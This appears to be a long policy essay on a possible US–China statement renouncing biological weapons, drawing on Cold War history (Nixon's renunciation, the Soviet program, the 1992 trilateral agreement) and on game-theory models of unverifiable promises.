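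Chinese diplomats are usually milder when they speak alone at the UN. At a meeting that Russia hosted in April 2022, China's deputy ambassador Dai Bing invited other countries to assess the Russian documents and hear what the United States had to say, China Daily reported. In October 2025 another Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, gave a speech on biological and chemical weapons without mentioning American laboratories. He called verification the best way to build trust (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). He may have had a temporary reason for restraint, since Trump and Xi met that month. China's spokesmen at home have been less cautious. Tan, for example, repeated the figure of 200 laboratories as fact.

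In the latest joint text, published by Russia on 20 October 2026, 18 countries including China asked the UN Secretary-General to review the rules under which he can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. According to *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), the rules have not changed since 1990, apart from some technical annexes. The article mentions no charge against American laboratories. Seventeen of the countries had issued a statement on the same investigation mechanism a year earlier. The rules may well need updating, but Western governments have a reason to be wary, because a review could weaken the mechanism's independence as easily as it could modernize the science. In the 2022 debate, Norway praised the mechanism as independent and free from the Security Council's veto.

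### Unit 731 and the Korean War

Chinese suspicion is much older than the quarrel over Ukraine. During the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 experimented on prisoners near the Chinese city of Harbin and killed thousands of them. Japanese forces also spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Historians have established from American records that after the war, the United States protected the unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their data, and that scientists from Camp Detrick, now Fort Detrick, interviewed them. Chinese officials who bring up Fort Detrick can therefore point to a real case in which the United States put knowledge of biological weapons ahead of justice for Chinese victims.

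The evidence for the next charge is much weaker. In 1952 China and North Korea accused the United States of dropping infected insects on their territory during the Korean War. A commission of sympathetic scientists under Joseph Needham, a British biochemist, accepted the charge after a visit. Captured American airmen confessed to taking part, but withdrew their confessions after they returned home. The United States denied the accusation and proposed an investigation by the Red Cross, which China and North Korea refused.

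In 1998 the researchers Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg published translations of twelve Soviet documents that a Japanese newspaper had obtained. In one, from 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao that the accusations were "fictitious". Others describe how North Koreans and Soviet advisers prepared false evidence for visiting investigators. Defenders of the charge object that the newspaper had only hand-made copies, so nobody could examine the originals. This warrants some caution, but the documents are consistent with one another, and the Chinese army's chief doctor in Korea also called the affair a false alarm in a memoir published after his death. The charge is probably untrue, but China has never withdrawn it, and many Chinese officials may sincerely believe it.

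The affair also shows why a government might refuse a joint declaration about the past. China could not accept the Soviet documents without admitting that it had misled its own people, and the United States would not sign anything that did not withdraw the charge.

### COVID-19

In March 2020 the Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian suggested that the US Army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. President Trump and his officials soon said it had come from a Wuhan laboratory. In 2021, as American pressure for an investigation grew, Chinese officials and state media called for one at Fort Detrick instead. Lo notes in *China, Russia ask UN to check biological warfare strength of US* that scientists largely rejected each government's attempts to link the virus to the other's biological weapons research.

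The exchange continued in Trump's second term. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government site about the disease with a page titled "Lab Leak", which presents an accident in Wuhan as the origin of the pandemic. Later that month China published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. In June a World Health Organization expert group reported that the available evidence favored natural spread from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared information the group had requested.

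Even if the White House is right, a leak from a civilian laboratory would not breach the BWC, which does not cover accidents. Most American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. A joint statement on state weapons programs therefore need not mention COVID-19. The difficulty is political, because any text that mentions biology and China will remind American politicians of Wuhan. A president whose own website says the virus came from a Chinese laboratory would have to explain why he was accepting a Chinese promise.

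### What the drafters would fight over

Neither government has published a draft, but their past statements suggest where they would disagree.

| Wording | Who would want it | Why the other might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Military biological activities" | China | The phrase covers lawful biodefense as well as weapons |
| Disclosure of "overseas laboratories" | China | It would seem to confirm the charge about 200 laboratories |
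| Opposition to misuse of export controls | China | The United States uses these controls to keep sensitive technology from China |
| Support for a verification protocol | China | Washington rejected one in 2001 |
| An account of past weapons programs | The United States | China says it never had one |
| Answers about toxin research at military institutes | The United States | China would be accepting the premise of the American charge |

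A sentence saying that both countries have always honored the treaty would be awkward for Beijing as well as Washington, because China and Russia have repeatedly told the UN that they have serious concerns about American compliance. Each government could describe its own record without endorsing the other's, but if the two claims appeared together, reporters might ask each government whether it believed the other.

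The word "transparency" would be risky in a joint statement because both sides could accept it and mean different things by it. American officials would be thinking of the gaps in China's CBM forms. In 2021 China and Russia proposed that the CBM forms also cover military biological work abroad, a change that would mainly affect the United States.

A promise about future conduct would avoid most of these disputes. Geng told the Security Council that China opposes biological weapons "by any country and under any circumstances", which is close to the language of Article I and which an American diplomat could accept. The drafters could cover laboratories abroad by borrowing from Article IV, which applies to a government's own territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. China could then tell its public that the promise covered American laboratories overseas. The United States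 could sign because the treaty already binds it to the same terms, and because a Ukrainian or Georgian health laboratory that accepts American money remains under the control of its own government.

Russia might still object to a joint statement, because a Chinese signature beside an American one would make it harder for Moscow to present Russia and China as united against American biological work. Beijing could reply that accepting a promise about the future did not mean withdrawing its questions about the past, but it might first have to decide whether to repeat its demand that the United States "cease".

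## What happened to earlier promises on biological weapons that could not be checked?

Governments have promised to give up biological weapons before, with no agreed way for others to check. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the Army destroyed its arsenal. The Soviet Union renounced them by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, then built the largest biological weapons program ever known. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement on ending that program, which is the closest precedent for a US–China statement about state programs. The three countries also agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped after eighteen months.

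### Nixon's renunciation, 1969–1970

By the late 1960s the US Army had been working on biological weapons for 25 years. It had seven agents for use against people and kept the filled weapons in refrigerated storage at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, according to *Biological warfare* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Tucker and Mahan's study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* also lists two agents for destroying crops.

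Nixon's decision grew out of a policy review requested by his defense secretary, Melvin Laird. The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes the papers that followed Laird's request. Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that the review was the first of its kind in more than 15 years. National Security Council staff found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" that explained what the weapons were for.

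After six months of work, the agencies concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The weapons were unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. The American ambassador to the UN also warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty there if the government had no settled position. When the National Security Council met on 18 November, it spent most of its time on chemical weapons, which suggests that biological weapons had few defenders left.

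A week later Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. The secret order behind the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the program to defensive research and required the CIA to keep watching what other countries were doing. Nixon's advisers thought he could do without biological weapons, but in the same order he kept America's chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did.

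The announcement left a gap for toxins, which don't reproduce as germs do. Officials could therefore classify them as chemical weapons and keep them. *The New York Times* reported that government departments disagreed about this. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well, however they were made.

The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center. Nixon also backed a British draft treaty that banned biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and it led to the BWC. The US State Department's historians write that the renunciation was supposed to clear the way for the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons, but senators took until December 1974, largely because of a dispute over tear gas and herbicides.

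Even the American government did not keep the promise perfectly. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA chemist had kept some shellfish toxin instead of destroying it. This was not a weapons program, and the amount was tiny compared with the Army's old stocks, but people in the agency had not carried out a presidential order that had been public for five years.

A clause in the secret order caused a more lasting problem. It allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents when this was necessary to determine what defenses the country needed. Other governments could not tell how broadly officials were interpreting it. In September 2001, American reporters revealed secret biodefense projects that, in their view, pushed the limits of the BWC. Rissanen writes in the *Verification Yearbook 2002* that, according to diplomats, the United States had left the work out of its yearly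 CBM forms.

Historians are confident about why the American program ended, because most of the internal papers are now public. The papers show that the review came first and that Nixon then announced its result as a promise. It is harder to say what the promise added. A quiet decision to stop would have saved the same money and destroyed the same weapons, though a later president could have reversed it more easily. The effect abroad is also uncertain. Britain had proposed its treaty before Nixon acted, so he did not start the negotiations, but they might well have failed if the United States had wanted to keep its arsenal.

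### Why Moscow signed and then expanded

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. It signed the BWC the day the treaty opened for signature, in April 1972, at about the time its leaders were starting a second, much larger program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to start this program to between 1969 and 1971. He and Milton Leitenberg also wrote the standard history of the program, based largely on interviews with scientists who had worked in it.

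Nobody outside Russia has seen a document that explains why Soviet leaders signed a treaty they intended to break. They probably signed because the treaty bound the United States without bringing inspectors to Soviet laboratories, and because refusing would have been embarrassing after Moscow had campaigned at the UN for a ban of its own.

More is known about the expansion, in which scientists who wanted money played a large part. Stalin and Khrushchev had allowed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko to suppress the study of genetics, so Soviet biology was far behind when Western researchers learned to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up. According to a defector who had heard about it from friends, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the country needed the new techniques for biological weapons. Zilinskas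 thinks Ovchinnikov probably added that the Pentagon was likely to use them too.

Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten medicines but give full support for one weapon. The remark may be invented, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and research funds. The generals listened to him because they believed that the United States was ahead in the most important nuclear technologies, and because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969.

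Genetic engineering played a role in these events similar to the one people now fear AI will play. It was a new technology in which a rival seemed to be ahead, and its supporters could get funding by calling it a military necessity. The BWC covered weapons made with it, but that did not stop the program.

### Did Soviet officials believe Nixon?

Many of these promises were apparently not kept. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that the Soviet Union increased its production of anthrax weapons at least partly because officials wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. They write that this belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of the program.

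American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the United States still had a hidden biological program. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, passed Moscow false reports that the program existed. Such deceptions were meant to make an enemy waste money. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, around the time the reports were arriving.

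The timing is consistent with the reports being the cause but does not prove it. If Zilinskas has the date right, Moscow had already decided on the new program, so the false reports are more likely to have enlarged it than to have started it. The scientists and officers who ran the program also benefited from the belief that America was cheating, whether or not they shared it.

Some Soviet officials clearly did believe that the United States was hiding weapons work. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the civilian branch of the Soviet program, later wrote that he had been sure of it until he visited American laboratories in December 1991. Nixon had promised to stop that work 22 years earlier, but his promise had not convinced Alibek, whose job gave him good reason to want to know the truth.

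### The program's size and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Defense Ministry ran five military laboratories. Nearly 50 other institutes and plants worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. One of these bodies, Biopreparat, was set up in 1973, supposedly as a pharmaceutical organization. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) judged that the program's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known program.

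The treaty probably affected how the Soviet Union organized its biological weapons work. After publicly renouncing the weapons, the government needed to hide the program, and Biopreparat provided both cover and civilian scientists. There is no sign that the treaty reduced the program's budget or delayed its plans.

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed infected meat. Police shot stray dogs, fire crews washed buildings, and clinics vaccinated tens of thousands of residents. The army did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

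American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but outside experts were divided. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, thought the intelligence reports relied too heavily on second-hand accounts, according to the National Security Archive. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the meat explanation. Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

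Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could not collect evidence in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and the government's list of the dead, drawn up to pay compensation. Their 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

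The team then plotted where the victims had been during the day in the first week of April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line. In the days when the victims could have caught the disease, the wind had blown in that direction only on Monday 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air.

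Hardly anyone now disputes that conclusion, but it does not establish what the laboratory was doing. Officers there said they had been working on a vaccine, and the evidence that the Soviet Union was making weapons comes mainly from other sources. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, when he was Russia's president, he was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The head of his own committee on biological disarmament then said he doubted it.

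Sverdlovsk shows how long a government can deny a breach when nobody has the right to investigate. Although the outbreak killed dozens of people in a large city, the denial lasted thirteen years and for a time partly persuaded some of the best-qualified scientists in the West.

### How defectors exposed the program

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. Western agencies had been collecting evidence for years, and since 1984 the United States had reported annually that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. But Pasechnik could describe the program from inside, and his account was strong enough for President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher to confront Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Internal papers show that Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up, according to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open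 the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

Historians are certain that the Soviet program existed and fairly sure of its size, but much less certain why it existed. The scientists who talked had worked in the civilian branch, where even managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, but under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to saying that it was only defensive.

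### The visits before the Joint Statement

Under pressure from Bush and Thatcher, Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit, describes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) how long the governments argued over vaccinations, team sizes and which buildings counted as part of a site. The delay gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

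The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. At one, their hosts closed off laboratories, falsely claiming they were under quarantine. At another, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said some of the milling machines were for grinding salt.

The Soviet government wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites. At Pine Bluff it found derelict equipment and crumbling storage bunkers. This was good evidence that the United States had kept Nixon's promise, but the Soviets officially concluded that it had mothballed its program and could restart it. Alibek, who was on the team, drew the opposite conclusion. He moved to the United States the following year and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the Western visitors.

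### What the three governments promised

Yeltsin issued a decree in April 1992 outlawing biological programs that broke the treaty. That summer, new information from a defector suggested that banned work was continuing at Pasechnik's old institute, so the United States and Britain protested again. Senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September.

The US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) reproduces the resulting Joint Statement in full. The three governments confirmed their commitment to the BWC and agreed that biological weapons "have no place in their armed forces". A US–China statement could include that sentence almost unchanged. The rest was far more detailed. Russia listed the steps it had already taken, including halving the staff of its military biological programs, cutting research funds by 30 percent and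 dissolving the department responsible for offensive work. It also agreed to let visitors into civilian sites.

*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes an American official who described the text as a "careful codification" of steps that Russia had taken or would take. The official trusted Yeltsin's intentions but did not accept everything the Russians had told him, and he wondered whether the Russian negotiators themselves knew all the facts.

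| What the governments agreed in 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An inquiry into the St Petersburg institute, with foreign experts invited | The inquiry met for four days in November 1992 and found nothing wrong with current work; the American and British observers were not convinced |
| Visits to any civilian site in Russia at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews | Four sites, in October 1993 and January 1994, under rules that soon limited recording, sampling and access |
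| Comparable visits to American and British sites | Three in the United States and one in Britain, in February and March 1994 |
| A working group on visits to military sites | No visits |
| A working group on exchanging confidential accounts of past programs | The United States and Britain gave theirs in April 1994; Russia's, in October, fell far short |
| Working groups on joint biodefense, converting weapons plants and exchanging scientists | Not carried out |

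### Why the visits stopped

Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories was the most serious obstacle. Biopreparat was peripheral to the program, which centered on the armed forces, so even full access to civilian institutes would not have answered the main question. At three of the four civilian sites they visited in 1993 and 1994, the teams found signs of past weapons work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings, but no conclusive proof. The Russians also defined a site by its legal boundaries, which kept the teams out of suspicious buildings next door.

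The return visits, part of an arrangement meant to build confidence in inspections, caused trouble in the United States. Two of the sites Russia chose belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company. But they helped turn the drug industry, an important American lobby, against inspections, and he counts its hostility among the reasons Washington rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

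Reciprocity also shifted attention away from Russia. The United States and Britain wanted to investigate a known violation, and had at first made the return visits conditional on a good result in Russia. Russia wanted equal treatment, which allowed it to answer every question about its laboratories with one about American and British laboratories. Kelly considers reciprocity the first step in the loss of Western confidence, though he admits that the process might not have continued without it.

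The negotiations then stalled over laboratories in other countries, including former Soviet republics outside Russia. China's complaints about American-funded laboratories abroad could cause the same difficulty today.

By the mid-1990s the United States and Britain had other issues with Russia that seemed easier to settle. The last talks took place in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state about the matter and got no reply. Kelly blames Russia for most of the failure, but a Russian participant would probably give more weight to the unanswered letter.

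### What the Joint Statement changed

The talks and visits did produce results. They confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said and, in Kelly's view, encouraged Yeltsin to admit the Soviet violation. They also influenced his decision to drop a Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol that had preserved the right to retaliate with biological weapons. Some equipment at one institute was destroyed, and two former weapons plants changed to other work.

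Kelly is cautious about crediting the process. Russia was nearly bankrupt, and some institutes turned to civilian work because they needed the income. Yeltsin's decree also came five months before the Joint Statement. The statement may have helped him impose his policy on reluctant generals, but there is little evidence of what they did in response.

The process did not establish whether the military program had ended. Many senior directors of the old weapons institutes kept their jobs, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia dismantled what it inherited. The State Department now says Russia has an offensive program.

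The governments found it much easier to issue joint statements than to arrange visits, and none of their statements reopened a laboratory to visitors. In September 1998, more than two years after Primakov's letter, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin expressed "strong support" for negotiating a protocol to the BWC (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention*, 1998). In March 2000 the United States, Russia and Britain issued another statement to mark the treaty's 25th anniversary (Washington File, *Joint Statement on Biological Weapons Convention 25th Anniversary*, 2000). They issued one more for the 30th anniversary, while Washington was accusing Russia of having a weapons program. The American version left out some of the praise for the treaty that appeared in the British one, according to Arms Control Wonk's *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*.

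The United States and China would start from a weaker position than the United States, Britain and Russia did in 1992. Russia had a new president who wanted Western help and could blame the violation on the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Two defectors had told the West where to look. China still has the government that the United States accuses of running the old program, and that government denies the program existed.

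### Iraq and South Africa

South Africa joined the BWC in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological program, Project Coast, in 1981. The program was small and was meant partly to kill opponents of apartheid. The government closed it in the early 1990s as white rule was ending, and the public learned many of the details from hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. Treaty membership had neither prevented nor exposed the program, and the change of government probably did much more to end it.

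Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, so it made its biological weapons as a signatory rather than a full party. UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than the visitors to Russia had, but Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program until July 1995, when the inspectors' evidence forced a first admission. It admitted much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

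In 2002 Kelly wrote that it was "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had ended their programs, but that neither had cooperated enough to be trusted. Iraq had in fact ended its program. American investigators searching the country after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. Iraq's leaders could not prove this when they finally told the truth, because they had lied for so long and kept so few records of the destruction.

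## How could a promise that nobody can check change what states do?

Even without inspections, a promise could change what a government believes about its rival, and a state that expects the other side to stay unarmed has less reason to arm. A promise could also make a secret program riskier or harder to run. Exposure could do more damage to the government's reputation, officials might have to break orders and laws that followed from the promise, an employee might be more willing to speak up, and the general revulsion against biological weapons might grow.

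A promise may help if each government would be content without biological weapons as long as the other had none, but reassurance will not stop a government that wants them whatever the other does.

### Fear and temptation

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how two states that both want peace can still end up in an arms race. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. Biodefense is an example, since a state that sees a rival's army growing dangerous germs for vaccine research may start a weapons program out of fear.

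Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves mainly because he fears that somebody else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If they play only once, both cheat, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Reassurance can solve a Stag Hunt, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

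Governments sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. A joint statement would at least bring that option to officials' attention.

Governments also tend to assume that others can see their good intentions. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Officials who think this way treat a complaint about their defenses as proof that the other side has hostile plans. American and Chinese officials could easily misread each other's complaints about military laboratories in the same way.

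### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They show how much a government values each outcome, with higher numbers being better.

| | The other state refrains | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state arms | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state refrains. Refraining is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A government that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will refrain will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither state did. If it comes to see that chance as 70 percent, it will refrain.

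Now suppose that being the only state with the weapon is worth 5 instead of 3. Arming is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and refraining would be better only if *p* were greater than 2. Since *p* can't be greater than 1, the government arms even if it is certain that the other side will not, and a promise that only changes its beliefs won't stop it.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the example, the outcome a state fears is refraining while the other state arms, which scores 0. Vaccines, detectors or a nuclear deterrent could make this outcome less terrible, so a government would need less trust in the other state to refrain.

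| Situation | Arming alone | Refraining while the other arms | Refraining pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Better defenses | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Little to fear from the other side's weapons | 3 | 2.5 | 0, so it always pays |
| Weapon very useful to a state that has it alone | 5 | 0 | No possible value |

Reassurance matters only in the first two situations. Nixon's advisers in 1969 seem to have believed the United States was in the third, since they thought it could do without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Nobody outside the two governments knows which situation Washington and Beijing are in today. If AI made the weapons much easier to control, either government could move toward the last situation.

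### Why a dishonest state would also sign

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even in games like the Stag Hunt, a promise may give the listener no information. A government in the original example that has already decided to arm scores 3 if its rival refrains and only 2 if its rival arms, so it will promise to refrain in order to encourage its rival to do so. Honest and dishonest governments both gain from being believed, so the listener can't tell them apart by their promises. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't themselves change anyone's score.

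People do not always behave as Aumann's argument implies. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play such games for money. One version had the same threshold of 2/3 as the example above. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21 percent of the rounds. When one player could first tell the other in writing what he or she intended to do, this rose to 84 percent.

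But when the students in the same experiment played a Prisoner's Dilemma, 79 percent of the notes promised cooperation, and only about one sender in ten kept the promise. Charness also tried a version of the Stag Hunt in which senders had to choose their move before writing the note. Only 57 percent of those who then promised to cooperate had chosen to, compared with 94 percent when the note came first. A government that already has a secret program when it signs is in a similar position to the players who chose before writing, which suggests that a promise is better at discouraging a new program than at revealing or ending an old one.

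A joint statement also differs from a note because both sides speak at once. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages, and their results support Aumann. According to Charness, players in their experiment cooperated only half the time even after both had announced they would, and he could not determine why his own students were so much more reliable. Students playing for about ten dollars are weak evidence of what governments do, but the experiments suggest that people are much more likely to keep a promise when keeping it is in their interest.

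The effect of a signature on an outside analyst's beliefs can also be calculated. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 0.65 chance that the other state has no program. States without a program sign a bare promise with probability 0.95, and violators sign with probability 0.90, because refusing would look bad. After the other state signs, the chance that it has no program is:

(0.65 × 0.95) / (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.90) ≈ 0.66

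The analyst has learned almost nothing. If the analyst's government treats this figure as the chance that the other side will refrain, that chance is still just below 2/3, so the government arms.

Now suppose that signing carries a cost, such as opening some records, which honest states accept with probability 0.70 and violators with probability 0.20. The calculation becomes:

(0.65 × 0.70) / (0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.20) ≈ 0.87

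That is well above the threshold. The two cases differ in how much less willing a violator is to sign than an honest state.

Asking for a burdensome promise can make an innocent state look guilty, however. In this example the other state refuses almost half the time, and the analyst's confidence then falls to about 0.41, even though some of the states that refuse are innocent. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how this happened to Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. He reasonably feared that the United States, which was supporting his opponents, would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

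### Reputation, orders and whistleblowers

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words more believable. They can "sink costs" by paying for something at once, such as a troop mobilization. Or they can "tie hands" by making sure they will suffer later if they break their word, mainly because people at home will punish them. Either can work because a sincere sender will accept a burden that an insincere one probably won't (*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*).

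A public promise by two presidents constrains them to some extent, because a leader caught breaking it would look dishonest to the other leader and to the public. Other countries might also be slower to trust his government on trade or nuclear weapons. Jervis gives the example of Bismarck, who wanted Europe's powers to help him preserve the peace after 1871 but found that his earlier wars had made them distrust him.

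In the worked example, such a penalty would lower the threshold. Suppose a promise adds a one-in-ten chance that a state that arms is exposed and loses 5 points, so that arming is worth half a point less on average. Refraining is then the better choice if *p* is greater than 1/2, instead of 2/3. If being the only state to arm is worth 5 points, refraining can be the better choice only when the expected penalty is more than one point.

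A government caught with a biological weapons program already faces a penalty for violating the BWC, so a new promise deters it only through the extra damage from breaking that promise. Exposure also has to be likely enough to worry the government. Fearon's theory fits a public threat well because everyone can see whether a leader carries it out, but voters and foreign governments can't punish a weapons program they don't know about.

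The effect inside a government may be larger. Paxton, quoted in the NTI article on the September 2026 summit, lists security, prestige and "bureaucratic autonomy" among the reasons a state might pursue biological weapons. A scientist who wants a bigger budget can propose a weapon to get it, as happened in the Soviet Union. A minister could cite the president's public promise when refusing such a proposal, and military lawyers could turn the promise into orders. This would restrain ambitious subordinates, but not a leader who wanted the weapon and could issue a secret exemption.

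A specific promise would also help an employee recognize a violation, but the employee would still have to learn the project's purpose and find somebody safe to tell. China has no independent press, so an employee there would probably have to defect. An American with classified information could go to Congress or an inspector general, but would risk prosecution by going to a reporter.

AI could make such a leak less likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that each person in a secret program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is about 63 percent. If AI allowed 100 people to do the same work, the chance would be about 10 percent.

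### When spies are the only inspectors

Coe and Vaynman examine what it takes for an agreement to hold without inspections, when each side has only its own intelligence services to rely on. In a slightly simplified notation, their condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side's spies notice a failed round. *S* is the most the agreement can be worth to the tempted government, *G* is what it would gain from having the weapon, *k* is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the value of what happens in the next round. The left side is what the government can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. An agreement without inspections therefore needs good intelligence, a weak temptation to cheat, or some of both.

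This explains why the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s agreed to limit battleships without inspections but did not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, and spies could see it in the dockyard. A factory could switch from civilian to military planes, and the inspections needed to prevent this would have revealed other secrets. Britain, for example, did not want France to learn how small British stocks of war material had become.

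Biological weapons look much more like the aircraft than the battleships, because dual-use equipment keeps τ low. The model may even overstate the prospects for controlling them, because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns about a weapon as soon as it exists, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for years. But a secret weapon cannot frighten an opponent in a negotiation, so *G* may be smaller than for a nuclear weapon. Coe and Vaynman also leave out governments that would not arm even without an agreement, which would find a biological promise easiest to keep.

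Better inspections can sometimes solve the problem. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. No such device could show whether a government wants a virus model for a vaccine or for a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Dual Use Deception* after studying 24 military technologies. They find that agreements are hardest when outsiders can't easily distinguish military from civilian uses and when the technology is so widespread that inspecting it would expose many other secrets. They call this combination a "dead zone" and place biotechnology since 1953 in it, along with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. The BWC is the only agreement they find there, and they consider it flawed because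 of its verification problems. The 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons was an easier task, because battlefield use is much more visible than laboratory work. A promise about AI would cover design, which is even harder to observe.

### A stronger norm

Some governments may avoid biological weapons without weighing the costs and benefits, because most people find the deliberate spread of disease disgusting. Political scientists call a prohibition that officials follow in this way a taboo. Where a taboo is strong, leaders never have to reject the weapon because nobody proposes it.

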